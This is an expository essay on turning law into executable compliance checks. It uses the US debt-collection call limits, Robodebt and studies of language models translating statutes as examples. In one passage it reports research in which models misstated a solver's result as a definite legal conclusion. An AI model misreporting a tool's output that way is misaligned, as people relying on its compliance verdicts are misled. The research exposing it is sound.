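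The program returns "presumed compliance" rather than "lawful" because the rule's presumptions can be rebutted. If a call drops during a long settlement discussion, calling back immediately breaks the waiting rule, but the reason for the call may rebut the presumption of a violation. A call to offer a "one-time only" discount does not rebut that presumption if the collector could have extended the offer. Two unanswered calls within five minutes can count against a collector even if the weekly total is within the limit. These presumptions do not settle whether the collector's conduct as a whole is harassment, which the same regulation forbids under a separate standard.

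A coder can also turn each dated example in the commentary into an automated test, with a list of calls as the input and the CFPB's answer as the expected output. The test from the April example would catch the 168-hour error. Most statutes come with far fewer worked examples, so their coders have to invent test cases and ask a lawyer for the answers.

### How far coders diverge

Regulation F isn't unusually badly drafted. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) analyses a road transport regulation intended for automatic enforcement through tachographs, which record driving time, and finds that even this text is logically ambiguous.

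In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. A sensor had recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute. Working alone, each programmer wrote software that compared the speed with the limit and issued mock tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the results ranged from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

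Much of the disagreement was about how to count offences. If a car is over the limit in 200 consecutive readings, the driver might have committed one offence or 200. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the researchers on this choice, which a police officer with a speed gun never has to make. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin, because the car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit.

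The instructions explain part of the spread, because the researchers asked one group to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent. A third group received a software specification that a lawyer had reviewed, and its results still varied, but less. The participants were computer science students without legal training, so the experiment is weak evidence of how lawyers would have done. It also measured the number of tickets, and two programmers can differ by hundreds of tickets even when they agree that a driver was speeding. A check that blocks an action needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether the action breaks the rule.

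Alice Witt and colleagues studied coders who worked more closely with the text of a statute. Three people independently encoded the same Australian copyright provisions, and the researchers compared the three versions, looking at both the basic statements and the rules built from them. *ICAIL 2021*, an account of the conference where the team presented the work, reports that the similarity of the rules rose from 16% to 38% after cleaning. The basic statements were also more alike in the second week than in the first.

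Two coders can divide a sentence into different pieces and still write programs that reach the same verdict every time, so these percentages don't mean that the three programs would have disagreed about 62% of cases. The researchers also warned that they had only three coders, no standard measure of similarity and no definitive account of what the legislature had intended. Still, the differences make it harder to check one encoding by comparing it with another, because most of them may be harmless and a reviewer has to look through them all to find the few that matter.

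Involving lawyers doesn't solve the problem. *Cod(e)ifying The Law* (2022) presents early results from an experiment in which experts in law and computer science, alone or in teams, built tools to advise the public about a statute, and their approaches also varied considerably. The written specification in the speeding experiment is the most promising remedy so far. For Regulation F, a specification of a page or two would give the firm's answer to every question in the last column of the table, with a reason for each. Two coders who disagree could then use it to discuss the difference instead of discovering it in production.

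### Robodebt

The Australian government's "Robodebt" scheme shows the damage a wrong rule can do at scale. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but from 2015 to 2019 the government looked for overpayments by taking annual income from the tax office and spreading it evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 while earning nothing. The tax office correctly records an annual income of A$26,000. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. The person truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but now appears to have left out A$13,000.

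Suppose a simplified benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. If the system wrongly assumes that a person earned A$1,000 in a fortnight, it calculates that their benefit should have been A$425 lower. Over 13 such fortnights, this produces a debt of A$5,525, when the person actually owes nothing. The annual income total and the arithmetic are both correct, but the program averaged income over the year when the law required it to be assessed each fortnight.

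The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. From December 2016 the government sent letters demanding immediate repayment and expected recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with years-old payslips. After a court challenge, it conceded in late 2019 that this method of assessing debts was invalid. Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on Cracking The Code*, cite a report that the government would have to refund more than 400,000 debts worth about A$550 million.

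The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way would require a change in the law. The proposal went ahead without that change, and the documents that ministers considered did not disclose the need for it. Among other reforms, the commission recommended that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine.

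Louis de Koker points out in *Comments on Cracking The Code* that Robodebt was not a rules-as-code project, since nobody had tried to translate the statute faithfully. This makes it a more useful warning, because the software did what its owners wanted and would have passed tests against their specification. Only a comparison with the statute, or with a few real people's payslips, would have exposed the mistake. A debt collector that writes "seven calls per week" into its specification and tests the code against that phrase can make the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale.

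### The legal status of coded law

Firms that automate a legal rule usually each write their own version. In 2020 Mohun and Roberts argued in *Cracking the Code*, a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that governments should publish an official one. Legislators and programmers would draft the text and the code together, which could expose gaps before a bill became law. Businesses would no longer pay separately to interpret the same rule, and they would apply it more consistently. For debt collection, one official program could settle the question of the 168 hours for the entire industry. Mohun and Roberts found only limited experiments at the time, and they left open what legal status the code would have, who would manage its versions, and how anyone would find and correct errors.

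The OECD returned to the subject in July 2026 with a consultation on "Law as Code", its term for executable versions of the law in force that a state authorises and shares as public infrastructure, with links to the legal text. The text remains binding, and the code neither changes the law nor decides individual cases. Where the law calls for judgement or discretion, the code has to show this instead of converting it into a fixed rule. The OECD gives AI as a reason to act now, because AI systems need a reliable statement of the law and may also help to produce one. The next section discusses the problems with using AI for this.

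There are good reasons for a statute's text to prevail over code. Jeffrey Barnes, who wrote the first of the comments on the OECD's draft, argues that a statute is incomplete on its own. Courts read it together with other statutes and the general law, and must apply it to events its drafters never imagined. A law that made code authoritative and stopped judges from interpreting the statute themselves would breach the separation of powers in Australia. Barnes compares official code to the worked examples that drafters sometimes put in a statute. At common law, the rule prevails when an example contradicts it. Code might deserve even less weight than an example, because a court could hardly attribute the code's answers to Parliament if ordinary members could not follow the analysis.

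The main objection to official code is that it freezes one interpretation, a worry reflected in the title of Hildebrandt's *Freezing the future and scaling the past*. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, argues that legal protection depends on people being able to question what a rule means in their own circumstances. A written rule leaves room for this because someone has to interpret it before it has any effect, whereas self-executing code takes effect before anyone can raise the question. De Koker adds that code contains only the exceptions its authors anticipated, so an unusual case needs a separate remedy.

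Stating clearly that the legal text prevails answers only part of this objection. Diver gives the example of a benefits calculator whose answers people treat as legally accurate even when they are not. If every debt collector ran the same official program, few agents would place a call that the program forbade, and courts would get few chances to decide whether the program was right. The danger is small for counting days, where having a single answer is more useful than debating it. It grows with how much judgement a rule requires, which is why the OECD's condition about discretion is the most important part of its definition.

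Someone also has to bear the losses from mistakes in the code. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich paid on time. The office then claimed about A$335,000 in further interest, because the official responsible had typed details into a template and never read the letter it produced. A majority of the Federal Court accepted that no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest, so the letter did not record a legal decision. De Koker uses the case to argue that an agency should formally accept responsibility for errors in its code before anyone relies on it. Otherwise, a firm that installs an official check could follow it exactly and still be liable if a court reads the statute differently.

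## Translating law with language models and testing the result

Coding law by hand is slow. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, estimate that an experienced annotator needs five to eight minutes to write down a single rule, not counting the time to settle disagreements between annotators. Their software, which uses a language model, processed four policy documents for about $20 in total. A firm with hundreds of duties therefore has reason to let a model write the first draft, but this only saves work if checking the draft is easier than writing it, and the hardest errors to find are those that don't stop the code from running.

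### The usual pipeline

Most of these systems follow some version of the same sequence. For the call rules in Regulation F, it would look like this:

1. Software fetches the provision in force on the relevant date, with the definitions and exceptions it refers to. The call rules need the official commentary and the list of people to whom calls don't count.
2. The model fills in a fixed template, with fields for whom the rule binds, when it applies, what it requires, the exceptions and the source clause.
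3. The model turns the completed template into code.
4. A program runs the code to find syntax errors, and a solver may look for rules that contradict each other. Errors go back to the model for repair.
5. A second model, or the same one in a fresh conversation, compares each condition with its source clause and looks for lost exceptions and added prohibitions.
6. A lawyer reviews the result.

Early experiments by Georgetown University researchers show why retrieval and templates matter. They tested GPT-4o on the rules for food assistance and for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, in several states. Digital Government Hub's 2025 summary, *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, reports that the rules the model wrote changed with the wording of the prompt, so the researchers wrote a template by hand. When the model filled it in from memory, it got 0% of the state income and asset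 limits right and 100% of the citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states. Giving it the official policy documents largely fixed the errors in the limits.

Writing the eligibility program was harder, and none of the three prompt designs produced fully correct code. A short prompt produced unstable code with wrong results, and detailed instructions produced partly correct code. A chain of prompts, from a policy summary to pseudocode to the program, produced code that didn't run. Errors at one step of the chain could carry over into the next.

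Models newer than GPT-4o can reproduce more law from training, but not enough to skip retrieval. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), Bae found that Gemini 3.8 Flash, given no legal text, gave the correct revenue ceiling for Korean small businesses in 60% of cases.

What a test score measures also depends on the template. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) had a model translate data breach laws from 13 US states into Python objects. One Maryland clause lets a company delay telling people about a breach if a law enforcement agency decides that this would impede an investigation. The template records the clause as a permission, links it to the duty it qualifies, and adds the later duty to give notice "as soon as reasonably practicable" once the agency's concern has passed. The output passed 89.4% of the unit tests, but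 each test checked only whether one field of the template was filled in correctly. The conditions stay in the code as English phrases, so the program can't check whether a company gave notice in time.

### How much the models get right

The Dutch government runs an online portal where people can check whether an activity, such as installing an alarm system, needs a permit. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to rebuild 95 of the portal's decision models from the legal text. Each model is a network of tables that turns a user's answers into a result. Telling GPT-5.1 which inputs and outputs to use made its networks 37% to 54% more similar in structure to the official ones.

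Even then, its networks gave the official result in only 51% to 53% of test scenarios, averaged over the 58 decision models that Graus could test. The average was about 60% for the models that check whether a submission is complete, but these answer only yes or no, so random guessing would have matched half the time. The test was demanding because it gave unlikely combinations of answers the same weight as common ones, and Graus had turned off the language model's step-by-step reasoning. On the best of five attempts, a third of the networks matched the official version in every scenario. But a firm that codes a law for the first time has no official version to compare its attempts against, so it can't identify the best one this way.

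A reviewer can't tell from the layout of this kind of code whether it gives the correct results. One network for wind turbine noise looked much like the official one but gave the same result in only 30% of scenarios. Another, for alarm systems, had two decision tables instead of the official network's nine, yet it gave the same result in every scenario.

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate template. For each provision, GPT-5 writes a condition that tests whether the provision applies, a condition that tests whether the conduct complies, and any effect on other provisions, such as an exception that removes the need for consent. A verifier prompt scores the draft on five criteria, including logical completeness, and returns it with comments for up to ten rounds. To judge a case, a small model answers questions about who acted, what they did, and when and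 where they did it. The code then combines the answers.

The separate questions help catch details that a summary can skip. In one South Korean case, an agency passed 170 million facial images to contractors in June 2020 and published the details of the outsourcing in October 2021. A language model reading the case noted the disclosure and concluded that the agency had complied. One question on the checklist was whether the agency had disclosed the outsourcing in June 2020, and the answer led to a finding of a violation.

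The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of real violations that a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

| Law | Small model alone | Best rival method | Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 |

The Korean act has the most cross-references per article, and removing the template hurt most there, lowering the score by 30.9 points, compared with 1.6 on the AI Act. Without the scoring loop, the code had syntax errors and didn't run. More rounds didn't always help, and going from ten to 14 lowered the score on the Korean act by 16.3 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the loop doesn't establish that the code preserves the statute's meaning. Some of the errors probably come from the small model that reads the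 facts, but a score of 55 is far too low for code that blocks actions without supervision. The system's advantage is also smaller when compared with a strong model. On questions about the US Telemarketing Sales Rule, the test closest to debt calls, the system scored 92.0% and GPT-5 answering directly scored 90.7%.

Some provisions never become usable code. Datla and colleagues have a model extract single rules into a fixed format, merge duplicates, and ask whether an objective test could tell a pass from a fail. The answer was yes for 85.7% of the 77 rules from the US health privacy rule, but for only a third of the 51 rules from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act.

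The software also missed rules. It extracted at least one rule from 76% of the passages that human annotators had marked in the health privacy rule, and from 55% of those in the AI Act. On a scale from 0 to 1, the content of its fields averaged between 0.24 and 0.30 for similarity to the human version, which seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that the two match closely. The software typically erred by dropping qualifiers, getting the scope wrong when the words that determine it were in another passage, and blurring the distinctions between "may", "should" and "shall". Imperfect rules can still be useful. Filtering an assistant's answers with three of the health privacy rules cut violations on 60 prompts from 34% to 5%.

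### Code that runs and is wrong

Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined a January 2024 session in which GPT-4 had translated four legal statements into code. For three of them, the code ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule. According to one statement, if a manager must do something, the manager's secretary must write it in the agenda. GPT-4 noted in a comment that its code should impose no duty in the case of Dave, who isn't a manager. The code imposed the duty anyway, because it never checked who was a manager. Another program returned "true" for every input but passed three of its four tests, because "true" was the expected answer to those three. Wiles had accepted all three translations at the time. This was a tiny study of an old model, but a motivated reviewer missed the errors while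 looking at both the code and its output.

A subtler error is to add something that the law doesn't contain. Wang and Gilpin (2026), in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, call this assumption injection. It is hard to spot because lawyers also use background knowledge to read clauses, often rightly. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, compared this way of reading with strict logic on 400 examples from real non-disclosure agreements, each of which pairs a contract clause with a possible conclusion. They relabeled the examples using a strict test, in which a premise *P* entails a hypothesis *H* only if *P* ∧ ¬*H* is unsatisfiable, meaning that the clause can't be true while the conclusion is false. Of the conclusions that the original annotators had accepted, 71 failed this test.

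One clause, for example, limits the use of information to the purpose "for which it was disclosed". The proposed conclusion is that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause doesn't establish.

Five models were told to rely on the text alone, but when they answered directly, their most common error was to accept a conclusion that the text left open. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 20.3% of examples. When it translated the text into logic and a solver called Z3 worked out the answer, the rate fell to 3.9%. The solver uses only what is in the translation, but that includes any assumptions the model added. When translating a clause about returning documents, a model added permissions and duties that outlast the contract, none of which the clause mentioned.

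The pipeline has to run the solver itself because language models can misreport its answer. Wang and colleagues asked five models to report the solver's answer, and all five sometimes reported a definite conclusion when the solver, run on the same formulas, found the question open. The rate ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss-120b to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding cases where Qwen's code was invalid lowers its rate to 28.6%.

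Wang and Gilpin propose making unstated assumptions visible. When a conclusion doesn't follow, software computes the smallest set of extra statements that would make it follow, and a lawyer accepts or rejects them. Suppose a debt collector's agent has a consumer's Chicago number and wants to call at 8:30 a.m. Chicago time. Whether Regulation F allows the call depends on the local time where the consumer is, which the agent can't determine from the number alone. The missing assumption is that people with Chicago numbers are in Chicago. A lawyer would reject this as a general rule, since people keep their numbers when they move.

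This would let lawyers spend their time on the decisions that need it, and a long list of missing assumptions would be a warning that a provision is open to interpretation. Wang and Gilpin have not yet reported a trial with lawyers. The software also needs limits on which assumptions it may suggest, because the smallest assumption that makes a conclusion follow can be the conclusion itself.

### Testing a translation

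A good test would fail a plausible but wrong program. For Regulation F, good tests include calls at 7:59 and 8:00 a.m., the seventh and eighth call in a week, and the seventh and eighth day of the wait after a conversation. The test set should also include the dated examples in the official commentary. Someone other than the model should write the expected answers, because a model that misreads a rule can repeat the mistake in its tests. The model shouldn't see the answers either. Bae withdrew a first round of results after finding the names of evaluation files in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, the model working without legal text had named the correct revenue ceiling in 100% of cases, instead of 60%.

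A solver can find contradictions without any expected answers. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system that encodes financial statutes as constraints and uses a solver to check whether they can all hold at once. If they can't, the system revises the encoding. This check is easy to run, but passing it is weak evidence that the encoding is correct, since a program that wrongly allows 70 calls a week can still be consistent. The system also revises the encoding whenever a known violation comes out as lawful, until the solver returns the expected result. That case can no longer be used to test the encoding, because the encoding has been fitted to it.

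Comparing independent encodings of the same law is a better way to show a reviewer where to look. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models each turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the conditions across trees, and a solver found the combinations of facts on which two trees gave different results. A language model turned a selection of these combinations into short scenarios for a lawyer. About half of the pairs of trees with enough in common to compare differed on at least one combination.

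Eight models split four to four over how Article 5 of the AI Act applies to a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police. Four treated law enforcement use as exempt from the ban, while the other four exempted it only if the data had also been lawfully acquired. Human readers, including the European Commission and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, also dispute the wording, so a question like this should go to a lawyer.

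Other disagreements came from plain mistakes. EU consumer law makes the seller prove that a contract term was individually negotiated, but Kimi K2.5 turned this rule about proof into an extra condition that the consumer's case had to meet. Comparing encodings can't reveal an error they share, however, and Kimi and GLM-5.1 both mistook one example of a non-negotiated term for the full definition. Vernie and Grabmair also gave the models only the text of each article, without the guidelines and case law that a lawyer would consult.

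### Korean small businesses as a test case

These tests mostly compare a translation with someone's reading of the law. Records of how people applied the law are a more independent check. Bae wrote a program that determines whether a South Korean company is a small or medium enterprise (SME), a status that brings tax, financing and procurement benefits. Listed companies state in their annual reports whether they are SMEs, and Bae compared the program's results with 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 firms, covering fiscal years 2015 to 2023.

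The main size test limits a firm's total assets and its average revenue over three years, with the revenue ceiling set by industry. A firm that outgrows the limits can usually keep its SME status for a three-year grace period. New size tests took effect in January 2015, but a transitional provision let firms that had been SMEs under the old rules keep that status until 31 March 2018. The provision is in the addenda to the amending decree, so a coder who reads only the main text will miss it.

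| Rules in the program | Agreement, all years | Agreement, 2015 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Size limits and grace period | 87.8% | 83–86% |
| The same, plus the transitional provision | 88.9% | 89–90% |
| The same, plus a limit of one grace period per firm | 89.1% | 89–90% |

For this law, updating the revenue ceilings mattered much less than keeping up with the addenda. Applying the 2025 ceilings to every earlier year changed the size test's agreement with the companies' statements only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

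The transitional provision is also ambiguous. Protected firms "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the grace period rule. On a generous reading, a firm can't have both kinds of protection at once, so its grace period starts in April 2018. On a strict reading, the firm never gets a grace period. Bae's program uses the strict reading. The two readings give different results for 189 of the companies' statements; 130 match the strict reading and 59 match the generous one. A practising lawyer who reviewed the program also preferred the strict reading, but no court or ministry has settled the question.

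The companies' statements are unaudited self-assessments, not the law, and some firms repeated the previous year's sentence. But a firm that gives up a valuable status has probably thought about it, so the 130 statements are still some evidence. The result is sensitive to errors in the data. The split between the two readings was close before Bae corrected mistakes in the software that extracted the statements.

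Bae then had four models write the program. When Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the provisions it needed, its programs agreed with Bae's own in 98.9% of cases but with the companies' statements in only 89.0%. Testing only against Bae's reading of the law would have made the translation look almost perfect. Misread law does not explain the whole gap, because in a sample of the cases where Bae's own program disagreed with the companies, about a third pointed to ownership rules that the program leaves out.

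One of the generated programs got the right results for the wrong reason. The model had only the current law, without the transitional provision, so its program gave the protected firms an ordinary grace period. The results match those under the transitional provision for reports from 2015 to 2017 but differ from 2018 onward, so a test set that stopped in 2017 would not have revealed the error. Few deployers have thousands of independent answers to test their own rules against, but a debt collector could run a similar test on a small scale with court judgments and published enforcement decisions.

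### Amendments and the date of the act

Courts normally judge an act by the law that applied at the time. A dispute about a call may arise years after the rule has changed, so a deployer has to keep old versions of its checks working. Bae needed 39 versions of the Korean act and 45 of the decree.

Choosing the version of a law in force on the date of the act isn't always enough. In Korea, the transitional provision preserved an old status under new rules. In US income tax, the official document with a year's amounts comes out the previous autumn, so the newest document on a given day may apply to next year's tax instead of this year's. In Bae's comparison, using the previous year's amounts changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the returns.

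A rule that counts past events raises a similar question. Suppose the CFPB lowered the threshold for the presumption in Regulation F from seven calls to five on 1 July. A collector that had made six calls in the last week of June would need to know whether those calls count towards the new threshold on 2 July. A transitional provision in the amendment might settle this. If it doesn't, a lawyer has to choose a reading, and the firm should record that choice next to the code.

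Models and search tools have handled dates badly. Bae cites a benchmark on French tax law in which a standard retrieval system found the correct version of a provision 0% of the time. In another study, nine models strongly favoured the newer law when tested on nearly 52,000 Chinese civil judgments. Models merging amendments into German statutes got a single step exactly right only half the time. Ordinary software should therefore use dates to select the right version of a law, from an official source where one exists, before passing any text to a model.

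After an amendment, the deployer can write a new version with its own start date and compare it with the old one. Vernie and Grabmair suggest using their method for this, with the solver listing the situations where the old and new code give different results. A difference that doesn't correspond to a change in the legal text is probably a translation error. The same comparison is worth running when the deployer switches to a newer language model and regenerates its code. The law hasn't changed, so any difference means that at least one version is wrong or that the provision has more than one reasonable reading.

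## Deciding what to do with vague legal standards

Even a good translator can't turn some legal provisions into code, because nobody can list in advance everything those provisions forbid. Regulation F, as set out in the CFPB's *Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*, bans any conduct "the natural consequence of which is to harass, oppress, or abuse" someone. A lawyer can recognise many breaches of this ban but can't give a programmer a complete test for them. The deployer therefore has to choose a substitute test for its check to apply, and that choice affects who suffers when the check gets a case wrong.

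### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann coined a German term for the "porosity" of concepts, which William Kneale suggested translating as "open texture". In *Verifiability* (1945), Waismann imagines a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows gigantic. The ordinary meaning of "cat" doesn't settle whether it is still a cat, because nobody has ever had to decide. However carefully people define an everyday term, they may encounter a case they didn't anticipate.

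H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, later applied the term to law. In a 1958 article he discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. A judge deciding a doubtful case has to make a choice, because the wording of the rule doesn't settle the answer.

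Lon Fuller of Harvard replied in the same year that purpose matters even in the core. Suppose local patriots want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. Fuller's other example is a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A judge who looked only at the word "sleep" would fine the first man and let the second go, although the rule is presumably aimed at people like the second.

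Hart later accepted that an obvious purpose can help settle how a rule applies. Fuller's examples show a danger of deterministic checks, since a sleep detector in the station would always fine the wrong man. But cases like the memorial truck are rare, and a firm that handles thousands of routine cases can keep its code and let a person override it. Kolt and colleagues treat the method of interpretation as a decision for the system's designer, who might tell the system to keep to the text or to look for the rule's purpose. They also describe systems that reason by analogy from stored earlier decisions.

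Open texture is easy to confuse with ambiguity and vagueness, which need different treatment. An ambiguous text has two or more distinct meanings. In a New York case from 1960, a buyer and a seller disagreed about whether "chicken" in their contract meant any chicken or only a young one fit for frying. Once a lawyer picks a meaning, the programmer can encode it. A vague term has one meaning but no sharp boundary. The CFPB commentary says that "numerous" unsolicited texts a day for several days are likely to be harassment but gives no number, so a designer can choose one. Open texture remains even after these choices, because new kinds of cases keep appearing. The CFPB has settled that a ringless voicemail is a telephone call and a text message isn't, but a voice call inside a video game may raise the question again.

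Discretion is a choice that the law deliberately leaves to someone. In a debt collection case brought by an individual, a federal court may add up to $1,000 to the consumer's actual damages, with no formula for the amount. Software shouldn't make that choice for the court, though it can collect the relevant facts. Rules can also conflict even when each is clear. A collector that has used up its seven calls may still have to call a borrower under the mortgage servicing rules about ways to avoid foreclosure. Under the commentary, a legal duty to call can help rebut the presumption of a violation, which eases the conflict.

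### Rules, standards and machine-made directives

Legislators could avoid some of these problems by writing bright-line rules instead of standards, but rules cost more to write. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the classic economic account, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, for example by banning speeds above 55 miles an hour, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, for example by judging whether a driver's speed was excessive. Standards cost more each time someone asks a lawyer what they require or a court applies them. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often, and standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

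In its simplest form, the comparison favours a rule when *N* × *s* > *K*, where *N* is the number of times people will apply the rule, *s* is the saving each time, and *K* is the extra cost of working out its content in advance. A debt collector can do the same calculation for its own checks. If a lawyer charges $12,000 to turn the harassment ban into internal limits, and each borderline message would otherwise take $8 of a reviewer's time, the limits pay for themselves after 1,500 such messages. A busy agent could send that many in a few days. Automation therefore gives firms a reason to write rules even where the legislature chose a standard.

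This calculation leaves out the harmless conduct that a simple rule prohibits and the harmful conduct that it allows. Kaplow separates this problem from the choice between rules and standards, because a rule can also be complex. For example, a speed limit could vary with the weather, the traffic and the driver's record, but few drivers could learn it.

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that machines will remove this obstacle. Lawmakers would set a goal, such as keeping road deaths below a certain number. Software would translate the goal into a vast catalogue of simple commands ("micro-directives") and send each driver a speed limit suited to the conditions, the time of day and the driver's history. These limits would give drivers the certainty of a rule while fitting the circumstances as closely as a standard does.

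The prediction depends on whether lawmakers can state their goals. In *Tailoring ex Machina*, Klass criticises a related proposal for personalised law because legislators would have to fix both the goals and their relative weights before handing over to statisticians. Klass argues that people usually revise their goals while working out how to achieve them, and sometimes abandon them. In a later article, *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, Casey and Niblett themselves treat how to set the objective as one of two basic questions for any such project. The other is how to communicate the law's content to the people who must follow it.

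Endicott and Yeung (2021) argue that unrestrained personalisation is incompatible with the rule of law, and that it fails to respect individuals' agency and undermines the state's own. They accept that some uses have benefits worth pursuing. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* argues more broadly that code tends to eliminate the ambiguity and flexibility of legal language. It predicts that most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code will fail, as attempts to replace all standards with rules did.

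The worry about individual agency has less force when the command goes to a debt collector's software. Klass's objection still applies in full, because software can't give a yes or no for every message until someone decides how much distress is acceptable for each extra dollar collected, and Regulation F doesn't specify that amount. The software's commands also lack the authority of Casey and Niblett's micro-directives, which come from lawmakers, so a driver who obeys one has obeyed the law. A collector's software can produce equally precise commands, but a court is free to ignore them.

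### The designer's options

A deployer that has to apply a standard today can choose among at least six approaches, and can combine them.

| Option | Example in debt collection | Who bears the error | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter bright-line substitute | At most three contacts a week by any channel | The firm and consumers lose useful contacts. Consumers also bear any harassment within the limit. | The log shows lawful contacts that the check blocked, but not harassment within the limit. |
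| Statutory presumption or safe harbour | Seven calls in seven days | Mostly the consumer, who needs evidence to overcome the presumption | People complain about conduct that passed every check. |
| Weighted list of factors | Points for calls in quick succession or after a refusal to pay | People in situations that the designer didn't foresee | Similar cases get very different scores, or a new kind of abuse scores zero. |
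| Prediction of what a court would do | An estimated 15% chance that a judge would find harassment | Consumers at first, and the firm if it loses in court | A judgment goes the other way, perhaps years later. |
| Model's own judgement | A language model reads the history and decides whether the next message would harass | Whoever the model's bias disfavours, in every similar case | Little is visible unless people judge a sample of the same cases. |
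| Escalation | A compliance officer decides | The firm pays for the time, and the consumer may wait | The queue grows, or the officer approves nearly everything. |

A firm's own limit and a statutory presumption can run on identical code, but only the presumption has legal force. Courts also make subsidiary rules to help them apply standards, but in the United States they can't always do so. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) describes several areas in which the Supreme Court requires lower courts to apply a standard in its original, open form. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), for instance, the Court rejected a checklist of records that Florida's courts had demanded before trusting a drug-sniffing dog. A debt collector that writes its own checklist for a vague standard therefore has little reason to expect a judge to accept it in place of the standard.

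A stricter substitute for a vague standard is still attractive because the firm can test it thoroughly. A deterministic check can guarantee that an agent never exceeds three contacts a week, but the agent can harass someone with a single message.

Predicting how a court would rule is different from asking a model for its own judgement, though a language model may do both. A prediction should reflect how judges have ruled, including rulings that the model would consider mistaken. Judicial opinions are imperfect material for this because, as O'Keefe and colleagues report in the workshop proceedings, they often deliberately leave out part of the reasoning behind a decision. The proceedings also stress that explanations play a crucial role in law. A probability alone doesn't explain a decision, so a consumer who receives a distressing message would gain little from learning that a court had an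 85% chance of allowing it.

Escalation is the safest choice for a hard case, as long as the reviewer has time to think and sees the whole history. It can also improve the other options. If the firm records each decision with its reasons, a model can search these precedents, or a lawyer can turn them into a narrower rule. But the reviewer's early mistakes can also become policy if they are among those precedents.

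### Encoding the ban on harassment

Under the CFPB commentary, for example, a debt collector that complies with the frequency rule satisfies the general ban on harassment "solely with respect to the frequency of its telephone calls". Seven permitted calls combined with many emails can therefore still amount to harassment.

Even for call frequency, the number of calls alone doesn't settle whether a collector complied, because making six of a week's seven calls on one day would weigh against the collector. The commentary lists four groups of factors that may rebut the presumption of compliance. Software can record much of the information needed to assess them.

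| Factor | What software can record | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of calls | The gaps between calls and the number in one day | The commentary mentions two unanswered calls within five minutes, but not two within an hour. |
| Pattern of voicemails | The same figures for messages left | Whether an apology for an earlier message makes things better or worse |
| What the person said earlier | Dates and wording of refusals, disputes and requests to stop | What an unclear statement meant, and how long it should count |
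| How the collector behaved earlier | Abusive language, threats and calls at inconvenient times | How far one bad call affects a later, polite one |

Some of these statements also trigger bright-line rules elsewhere in Regulation F. With limited exceptions, a collector must stop communicating with a consumer who asks for this in writing. It must also stop using any channel the consumer has asked it not to use. A designer should code both rules as hard blocks that run before any weighing of factors. Otherwise, a low score on everything else could outweigh a request that is legally decisive.

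Suppose a consumer told the collector by telephone on 22 June 2026 that the debt wasn't theirs. On Wednesday 8 July, the collector's agent calls at 6:00 p.m. and gets no answer. It has sent five emails since Monday. At 6:04 p.m. it proposes to call again. This would be only the second call in seven days, so it passes the frequency check.

A simple scoring system might add three points for a call within five minutes of an unanswered one, two for a dispute in the past 30 days, and one for each email beyond three in a week. The proposed call scores seven. If the system escalates anything that scores five or more, a person has to approve the call. Waiting until Thursday would lower the score to four, and the call could go ahead without approval.

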